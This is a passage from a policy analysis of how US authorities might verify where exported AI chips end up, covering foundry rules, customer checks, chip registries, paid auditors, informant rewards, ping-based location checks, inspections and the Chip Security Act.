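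In practice, according to Avellar and Grunewald, sellers mostly collect documents: the customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some also compare these with the local business registry. The results normally stay in the seller's files. BIS sees them if it investigates or if the seller applies for a license, so if a sale needs no license, probably nobody outside the company will read them.

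### The presumption that an advanced chip is controlled

Chip factories have stricter duties because of a case involving Huawei. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and the chips turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. A factory that makes chips for other companies depends on the designer to explain what a chip is for, and the designer can lie.

In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip under 3A090.a. Unless they can overcome that presumption, they need a license to ship the chip to any destination for which such chips require one, so the factory no longer has to detect the designer's lie.

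*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) describes three ways companies could originally overcome the presumption. The designer could be approved by BIS or qualify as "authorized". The factory could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Small designers without approved status relied mainly on verification by the factory or a packaging company.

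The rule counts transistors in the finished chip because a designer can combine several dies after they leave the factory. If the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 were split evenly across three dies, each die would have fewer than 27 billion, so the count for a single die would reveal little about the finished chip. The packaging company sees what goes into the final product.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished both kinds of verification for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five countries that BIS considers diversion risks. According to 이형두, the change targets Chinese investors who set up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and order chips that stay just under the transistor limit. BIS says the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced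 factories in third countries.

An honest startup in Malaysia faces the same restriction. If it designs a networking chip for a 7-nanometer process, the factory must presume that the chip is an AI accelerator, even if it has only 5 billion transistors. The startup can ask BIS for approval, or the factory can apply for a license. Either takes time, and a small company may lose its place in the factory's schedule. South Korean companies could also lose business, since six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean.

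### What the factories report

BIS has not necessarily vetted authorized designers itself. According to the law firm WSGR, a designer could originally obtain the status if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the United States treats as partners, and had no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also had to agree to give the factory certain information, which the factory would pass on to BIS. Under the original timetable, designers that sought the status after 13 April 2026 could hold it for only 180 days, though BIS changed dates in a note to the entry that month.

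Under the December 2025 text of BIS's *Part 743*, the factory must file a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives the name, address and contact person of each authorized designer the factory supplied, the products it made for that designer, and how many chips of each kind it sold. It leaves out designers that BIS has approved by name, which include Nvidia, so large, familiar companies barely appear. This fits one of the aims in the rule's notice in the Federal Register (2025), better reporting on "newer customers who may pose a heightened risk of diversion".

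The factory also attaches a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions. Each "yes" is a warning sign, and the factory has to write down how it resolved it. Some questions are simple, such as whether the designer lacks a website, has a phone number with a different country code from its address, or shares an address with a military facility. Others need research, such as whether the designer's senior engineers overlap with those of a company on a US government restriction list. There are also questions about whether the designer is overpaying, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether a payment comes from a country with no other role in the deal.

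A competent front company can pass the simple questions with just a website and a local phone number. It would find it harder to explain why it needs 200,000 advanced chips when it has ten employees. The quantities in the quarterly reports help because BIS can compare them across factories, which no single factory can do. But the factory fills in the form, and it earns money only if it accepts the order.

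Doubts about enforcement also weakened the rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the government to enforce it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, Moolenaar wrote that the announcement of May 2025 had left it unclear whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Tom's Hardware describes the announcement as ending enforcement of the foundry rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since said it concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation. BIS also tightened the presumption in November 2026, which suggests it considered the foundry rule still in force. Still, factories had to work with this ambiguity for about eighteen months.

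### Reports on US-owned buyers

US-owned buyers in the five diversion-risk countries need no license for AI chips as long as the newest reporting requirement is met. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster.

To confirm that a sale qualified, BIS has to know who the buyer is, which US company owns it, how many chips it received and where they went. Reexporters have to report too, so BIS should now learn about chips that are shipped from Taiwan to Johor and never appear in the export filings submitted through the Automated Export System.

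BIS does not approve these sales, however, and the company that reports them is the one that wants to make the sale. The seller also knows little about what happens after delivery. Its report on a US-owned site in Singapore, for example, might be accurate when filed but wrong six months later. A validated end user, by contrast, has to log its own chips and report on them twice a year.

### How Avellar and Grunewald rated ten measures

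In their September 2026 study, Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that could be introduced within about a year. They drew on nuclear inspections, banking, research on verifying AI agreements, and their own analysis of the gaps in export enforcement. They kept ten measures that could work with existing laws, technology or institutions, had a reasonable chance of detecting or deterring violations, and were not too expensive, too burdensome for companies or too difficult for BIS.

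Each measure's effectiveness is rated against three kinds of adversary: well-funded buyers with links to a state, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers set up to sell chips to forbidden destinations. "High" means that the measure is hard for any of them to evade, "medium" means that a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means that an adversary with moderate resources could evade it alone. Maturity describes how far the measure, or something close to it, is already in use. The last column rates how much access the measure needs to a company's buildings, systems or private information.

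| Measure | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
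| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks using signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Deeper customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

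The ratings are the authors' judgment. Nobody has tested how many violations each measure would catch, and some ratings are debatable. The study rates on-site inspections as hard to evade, yet prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants used dummy servers to deceive Commerce Department inspectors. It also rates document tracing as "not invasive", which it defines as relying on public information or on what a company already reports. But the auditor would read contracts, internal transfer forms and warehouse records, which companies normally keep private.

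The ratings are more useful for comparing measures. Three of the five measures that check the chips themselves are rated high, while none of the four that rely mainly on documents and company records about the buyer is rated above medium. This is plausible because a smuggler can forge a document more cheaply than a working accelerator.

### Following the paper trail

To trace documents, an auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and collects each chip's records, from the manufacturer to the final building. The auditor first compares the license, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match, then uses the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's logs to check whether the goods moved as declared. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading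 on an online platform run by BIS.

The method covers only direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries, which leaves out much of the trade in which diversion happens. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, an auditor would need that company's records, and probably its government's help to get them. BIS already has the authority to review the documents the method uses, though it is unclear how systematically it does so.

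Avellar and Grunewald would require the deeper customer check, which includes a software search for hidden owners, only for sales that BIS considers high-risk. The search is limited by the data available to the software, so a company registered last month in a place that does not publish ownership records can get a clean result even if it has hidden owners.

An audit of these checks would test whether the seller did the work and whether it avoided asking awkward questions. BIS could require an audit for any customer that buys more than a set number of chips in twelve months. An exporter could fail to disclose that a customer had passed that number, so the BIS platform would compare audit reports with licenses and shipment records and flag any such customer without a report. Chips shipped from Taiwan have no US export filing, however, so for those the platform would have to rely on the seller's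 own invoices.

Comparing a customer's declared use with its business is the weakest of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald would assign this check to auditors with local expertise, because business records can be hard to obtain and a customer may submit false ones. They also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing. A size threshold that exempts small customers could therefore miss those uses.

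### A central registry of chips

BIS has no list of who owns which AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose a registry of serial numbers and owners, ideally covering reexports as well as exports from the United States. BIS could use it to find inconsistencies, such as two companies reporting the same chip, and to select chips for the random return requests in the table.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. In a small precedent for such a registry, BIS requires exporters who ship certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries to report the serial numbers by the end of the following month. A chip registry would require more, because someone would have to update it every time a chip changed hands.

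BIS would also have to deal with the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had no power to demand records and still linked 78 percent of the chips to an owner, which is encouraging for a registry. But it could match only 15 percent to a particular facility, and smugglers are most likely to be among the unidentified owners.

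The registry can't show by itself that a chip has moved, because it would rely on owners to update it and a smuggler would leave the old entry in place. But inspectors could compare chips with their registry entries, which they mostly can't do with BIS's existing records. The registry would also attract spies, because it would show which companies are building up computing power and how fast.

### Auditors paid by exporters

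BIS does not have the staff to audit thousands of sales, so Avellar and Grunewald would let private auditors do much of the work. BIS would accredit the auditors, and exporters would pay them. No such system exists for export controls today. Onni Aarne and Grunewald set out the idea in a separate paper in March 2026.

The main advantage of having exporters pay for audits is that the number of auditors could grow with chip sales without a larger budget from Congress. Exporters could afford this, since even a $250,000 audit would add only 0.5% to the cost of a $50 million order (2,000 H100s at $25,000 each).

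An auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to please it, because an auditor who keeps finding violations may lose the client to one who doesn't. Accreditation partly addresses this, since BIS could withdraw it and the auditor would then lose all its export clients at once. But that threat works only if BIS finds out about bad audits.

In 2013, Esther Duflo and three colleagues published a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a stronger safeguard against false reports. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

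BIS could copy all three changes by collecting a fee from exporters and assigning the auditors itself. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where pollution can be measured again with an instrument. If an auditor concludes that a company has no hidden Chinese owner, a second auditor may read the same forged documents and agree. The method would work better for counting chips than for establishing who owns the buyer.

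### Rewards for informants

The people most likely to know about a diversion are those who took part in it or worked nearby, such as a sales manager, a warehouse worker or an accountant. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025 to give them a reason to come forward. The bill would have BIS pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects because of their information, and would protect them from retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has run a similar program since 2011 and has paid informants more than $2 billion.

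An informant's reward could be more than most warehouse workers would earn from a smuggler. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so the fine for $50 million worth of chips could reach $100 million, and the informant's share could be $10 million to $30 million.

But the informant's reward depends on the fines BIS collects. A shell company that has shipped its chips to China and closed its bank account will not pay, so an informant who reports it may receive nothing. The bill would probably work best inside companies with money and a US presence, such as server builders, distributors and cloud companies. Super Micro's compliance staff, for example, allegedly raised concerns about suspicious purchases long before prosecutors made the case public.

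Informants can also report deception that documents rarely reveal, such as a false owner or a forbidden use. Five of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protection for whistleblowers. However, large rewards attract weak and malicious tips, and BIS would need investigators to sort through them. Small sites also have fewer employees who could report a violation.

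### What BIS has to tell Congress

BIS also controls what outsiders can learn about its decisions. Until 2025, Congress had no regular, detailed account of the licenses the agency granted for sales to blacklisted companies. The Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which President Trump signed in August 2025, requires BIS to report yearly to the responsible committees. For each license application, the report must include the name of the applicant, the goods and their classification, the end user and its location, the estimated value, the date and the decision. It must also list the date, place and result of the agency's checks on end users.

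The law covers only buyers that operate in a D:5 country and are on the Entity List or the list of military end users. It does not cover the licenses for G42 in Abu Dhabi, or H200 licenses for ByteDance and Tencent unless the government puts those companies on one of the lists. Congress therefore receives less detail about the largest chip sales to China than about a listed company's application for a spare part. The House version of the AI Overwatch Act would narrow this gap by requiring the administration to notify Congress before it approves such exports.

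The public sees even less, because the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS publish totals but keeps the details of individual applications confidential. Companies have good reason to want this confidentiality, since competitors could otherwise learn who buys their chips and at what price. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether BIS applies its own conditions, and they had to learn about New Matrix's empty office from a newspaper.

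### One order of 2,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in Johor orders 2,000 H100s from a server builder in Taiwan. The buyer's ownership chart ends with a holding company in Delaware, so the seller plans to use the exclusion for US-owned buyers. But a company in Shenzhen owns the Delaware company through a nominee, who holds the shares on its behalf, so the sale needs a license. The Shenzhen company also intends to move 500 of the chips to China after a year.

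The chips do not appear in TSMC's quarterly report because TSMC made them for Nvidia, an approved designer. The foundry rules are designed to catch designers who lie about a chip, but in this case only the buyer is lying. There is also no US export filing, because the servers go from Taiwan to Malaysia.

The seller's ordinary customer check has a better chance. A payment for the servers comes from a Hong Kong company that has no other role in the sale. The chips alone can draw 1.4 megawatts, but the delivery address is a small rented warehouse. These are red flags that the seller has to ask about. If the buyer says the Hong Kong company is a lender and shows a contract for space in a larger data center, many sellers would accept this and ship.

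The seller then reports the sale to BIS, which probably learns about the 2,000 chips for the first time. Delaware's public register does not list the holding company's owners. The Treasury may not have their names either, because in March 2025 it stopped requiring US companies to report their owners.

Under the proposals, the deeper ownership check would be the best chance to stop the sale. Software might find that the nominee is also a director of two companies in Shenzhen. Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business would not help, because cloud companies normally buy accelerators. An audit would catch a seller who never asked about the Hong Kong payment, but not one who asked and believed a convincing lie.

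Suppose an auditor also traces the documents for 30 of the chips. If the buyer had diverted 200 of the 2,000 on the way to Johor, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the buyer had diverted only 20, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and the auditor would need to trace almost 280 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Even then, the auditor would notice a diverted chip only if its documents looked different from the others, and the buyer writes the last of those documents. In this case, all 2,000 chips arrive and the trace finds nothing wrong.

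A year later, 500 of the chips go to Shenzhen, but the registry still lists them in Johor. If one turned up elsewhere, perhaps in a customs seizure or a warranty claim, BIS could trace it to the Johor company within minutes and ask to see the other 1,999. The report to Congress would not include the order, because nobody applied for a license.

One of the technicians who removed the chips could report the removal, but the reward would depend on whether BIS could collect a fine from a company in Malaysia whose real owner is in China. If nobody does, the records will still show 2,000 chips in Johor.

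## Checking where exported chips are

If a buyer moves 500 chips from Johor to Shenzhen and leaves the records unchanged, BIS can find out only by checking the chips themselves. An inspector can visit the data center, watch it over live video or ask the owner to hand over particular chips. A computer can also send each chip a message and time the reply. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification.

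### Timing a chip's reply

Each recent AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key. The chip can sign a message with this key, and the signature proves which chip produced it. Engineers call this attestation. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute, says that Nvidia puts the key directly on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove (quoted in Mulligan 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

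A location check has three steps:

1. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
3. The server stops the timer, confirms the signature and converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers between the server and the chip:

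Maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away. The area within that distance includes Singapore, Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

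The reply does not show whether the chip is in Malaysia or Indonesia, which matters if its license names only one of them. A second landmark can narrow the area. If the chip also answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 1 millisecond, it is within 100 kilometers of that city and therefore in Malaysia.

Light is about 50 percent faster in a vacuum than in fiber. A regulator who wants a limit that holds for any type of connection can allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. The limit in the Singapore example then rises to 750 kilometers, still far less than the distance to China.

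Mulligan reports that earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network around the countries with the most smuggling could be smaller. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals often cannot get through data center walls and are easier to fake.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. But a busy network, an indirect cable route or the time the chip needs to sign the message can slow the reply. If a chip in Johor, about 25 kilometers from the landmark, takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the formula gives a maximum distance of 3,000 kilometers, so the test cannot rule out that the chip is in Shenzhen.

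A slow reply would therefore give BIS a reason to investigate, especially if the same chip had replied in 2 milliseconds a month earlier, but it would not prove smuggling. Mulligan adds that deliberately delayed replies would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

If a chip does not reply, it may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data center with no internet connection. In the Johor example, the location check could confirm that 1,500 chips were still nearby, but not the other 500. BIS would then have 500 serial numbers to ask the owner about, much more information than it can get from export records.

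The method also can't locate a chip until the buyer installs it, switches it on and connects it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it would miss diversion during shipping or storage. This gap is serious because, according to Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit. The boxed chips that officials found at Megaspeed's site in Malaysia could not have responded to a landmark server.

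US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report based on two people with direct knowledge and quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a box stops being useful once someone unpacks the chips, which is about when timing checks can begin. BIS could also set a deadline for the first timing check after delivery, because a chip that never reached Johor would miss it.

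The result is only as trustworthy as the chip's key, the landmark servers and the network between them. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an adversary could interfere with the measurements. They suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip at a specific location. Given these weaknesses, their high rating of the method's effectiveness seems too generous.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, says nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

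### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version of the timing check on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google's commercial cloud, which suggests that whoever runs the checks could rent landmark servers instead of building them.

Nvidia has since built its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it as an optional service that would let data center operators monitor their chips' temperature, power use and performance. The finished product uses a small program that the operator installs on each server. Nvidia says it can show an operator's chips by location and check their integrity through attestation. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they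 should be.

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would make its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

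Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, some of which were designed by companies other than Nvidia. According to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, the software supports the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but attestation, which proves a chip's identity, works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The software can therefore list an H100 without verifying its identity, although the prototype suggests that the chip is capable of attestation.

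Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that customers use to verify the location of their chips for BIS audits. Honest customers can use it to answer questions quickly, but a customer that has sold its chips has a strong reason not to cooperate, so BIS or Nvidia would have to treat missing data as a warning sign. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Nvidia had deployed the software against smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

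### What the timing checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware, the built-in software that would let a chip answer landmark servers. Between 100 and 500 servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the system covered a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year, which is negligible for a chip that sells for $25,000.

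These figures do not include the staff needed to investigate failed checks. If 1 percent of a million honestly used chips failed a check in a given month because of repairs or network faults, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips. BIS has about a dozen export control officers abroad, so it could not visit all of those chips. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which seems to describe the cost of the whole system more fairly than these figures do.

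### On-site inspections

Avellar and Grunewald propose inspections in which the data center would first send BIS or an accredited auditor its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its server racks, its shipping records and the names of the employees who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample, check that the machines work and look for signs that someone has replaced the labels. They would then upload photographs marked with the time and place to a BIS database.

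The Super Micro case prompted some of these precautions. One defendant allegedly set up dummy servers with copied serial numbers and posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet. They also suggest having a powered-on chip confirm its identity by signing with its cryptographic key, which a dummy server cannot do. This step would make an inspection much stronger than a label check or a timing check alone, because the inspector knows where the machine is and the signature shows which chip is inside.

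Even without a reliable inventory, inspectors can check whether a building has enough power for the chips bought for it. If a company has bought 10,000 chips for a building with enough power for 500, it needs to explain where the rest are.

Inspections of known sites can miss what is happening elsewhere. In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Similarly, a chip inspector in Johor, Malaysia, might find that 500 chips are missing without learning that they are in Shenzhen, China.

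CSET's researchers compared inspections with timing checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. That makes a strong case for using timing checks first. But the simulations rest on assumptions about how well each method works, and nobody has yet run a government timing system at scale. CSET would still use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

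### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip to discover a large diversion. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and an inspector looks for n chips chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them is missing is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, the probability that a checked chip is in place is 1 − f, and the probability that all n checked chips are in place is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 60 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance for other percentages of missing chips.

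| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the Johor example, a quarter of the chips are missing, so 11 checks would probably be enough to detect this. The total number of chips hardly affects how many checks are needed, as long as it is much larger than the sample. A buyer that has moved only a few chips would probably escape notice, but small losses also matter less for export controls.

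The formula assumes that an inspector always recognizes a missing chip. If a replica or a forged record deceives the inspector half the time, the chance of discovering a 5 percent loss with 60 checks falls from 95 to 78 percent. If the inspector accepts a replica for every missing chip, more checks do not help.

The chance of detecting missing chips also depends on which chips BIS samples. Suppose a country has 100,000 controlled chips spread equally across 50 sites, and one site has lost 500 of its 2,000. That is a quarter of the site's chips but only 0.5 percent of the country's. Sixty random checks at that site would almost certainly reveal the loss, while 60 spread randomly across the country would have only a 26 percent chance of doing so. BIS would therefore do better to concentrate its checks on sites it already has reason to suspect, such as one where a group of chips has stopped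 responding.

### Live video

In one of the two video inspection methods that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the data center installs fixed cameras, each in view of another so that any tampering is visible. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that shows which device produced the footage. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in cases that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to monitor test stands for missile engines.

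An employee can also carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording for live video. This method suits sites that cannot install fixed cameras, and an auditor can arrange it soon after a suspicious timing result.

Both methods are cheaper than a visit, but AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald recommend unpredictable requests and, for fixed cameras, laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment, so that anyone faking the video would have to fool several systems at once. CSET does not currently consider video secure enough to count as a location check.

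### Requests to return a chip

BIS could also pick a serial number at random and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Officials would check the chip and send it back. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation. Inspectors would not have to travel, but the offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

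They argue that the requests would add little to the work that data centers already do when chips fail. A study of 1,056 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or nine out of every 2,000. That rate supports their argument if BIS spreads its requests over a whole country, but less so if BIS focuses on a single suspicious site. If BIS requested 60 of the 2,000 chips in Johor, the site would have to remove almost seven times as many as it normally replaces in a year. Eleven requests would be more manageable but would still roughly double the number of removals. BIS could lend the owner spare chips in the meantime.

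Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but CSET finds that such inspections by mail fall short on security. CSET's caution seems justified, because the deadline sets a much looser limit on how far away the chip can have been than a 5-millisecond reply does, and the method depends on officials who may never have handled an AI chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

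BIS could make some of these checks a condition of individual licenses. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require checks for exported AI chips in general. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a companion bill six days later. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

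CSIS describes two main duties in the original bill. Chips under 3A090 and computers under 4A090 would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. The duties depend on each other, because a seller that never checks its chips will have little to report, and a failed check achieves little if the seller doesn't have to report it.

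The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have one year after enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories".

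The amended bill therefore does not require timing checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, company statements and location signals as ways to comply. The Commerce Department would learn little beyond what sellers already report if it accepted company statements, but far more if it required regular signals from every connected chip. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, giving owners time to prepare. The department could solve this by making the audits unannounced.

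CSET would let companies choose a method at first, so that they can test different ones, and let BIS decide later whether to impose one. It would accept any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET thinks only timing checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria, so companies would have far fewer options than under the bill.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, points to a clause that bars the department from using the act to require kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A chip found in Shenzhen would therefore keep working. BIS could refuse the owner's next order and prosecutors could charge those responsible, but neither step would recover the chip. Mulligan notes that geofencing could help with enforcement but might require more extensive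 changes to the chips.

The act is now part of the defense bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). If the final law keeps the committee's one-year deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to introduce the requirement by December 2027.

### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, wrote in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an earlier letter, it and other industry groups had asked Congress to have the technology reviewed before passing a law. Some critics thought the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

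Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Less than three weeks after the magazine published its article, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own tracking software.

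That makes it hard to argue that checks are infeasible for Nvidia's newest chips. That argument is stronger for older chips without working attestation and for manufacturers that have not built such a system. A firmware update would also be quicker than a new design. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimated that the change could take as little as six months.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects on more practical grounds that the act does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. A location check is useful only if someone knows where the chip should be. CSET would make a single organization responsible for tracking this, even when a chip changes hands. Data centers kept offline for security could not respond to a landmark server, so they would need on-site audits, which the committee's version allows.

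### Security flaws and foreign trust

Critics compare the act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages. Security experts warned that this backdoor would weaken the encryption for everyone. Nvidia has argued that kill switches and backdoors would be bad for its chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check does not decrypt anything. Tao Burga, who also proposed the conditional export controls, told Mulligan that the check would not reveal anything about the customer's work or the chip's exact location. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is therefore weak. Still, any new firmware can contain mistakes, and a flaw that affected every exported chip would be valuable to attackers. The risk is probably small if the update only lets the chip sign messages with a key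 it already has, but it would be greater if the system also collected detailed data about how each chip is running.

Foreign customers may distrust tracked chips even if the technology is secure. Transformer describes the concern that governments would see the chips as tools of US surveillance and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. That distrust would matter less while Chinese chips remain slower and scarce. A customer in Jakarta might also object less to a check that shows only that its chips are somewhere in the region than to one that reports its computing activity to the US government.

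A tracking requirement could also give Beijing another reason to limit imports of the H200s that the United States now allows. In 2025, after the act's introduction, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company denied that they contained backdoors or kill switches. Supporters of H200 sales to China would see new import limits as a drawback, but people who want to stop all sales of AI chips to China would not.

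### Whether checks would permit more sales

Some supporters expect location checks to help US chipmakers sell more chips abroad. Without a way to find diverted chips, the United States has to restrict sales to every country smugglers might use, and rebuilding.tech argues that these broad restrictions make US companies less competitive. Mulligan suggests that checks could make it easier to sell to "swing states", countries on good terms with both the United States and China.

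Companies that sell verification technology make the same argument. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* contends that smugglers rely on exporters being unable to compare a chip's declared destination with its true location. GeoComply sells location checks and would profit if Congress required them, so its claims about their benefits deserve more scrutiny than those of a research group with no financial interest.

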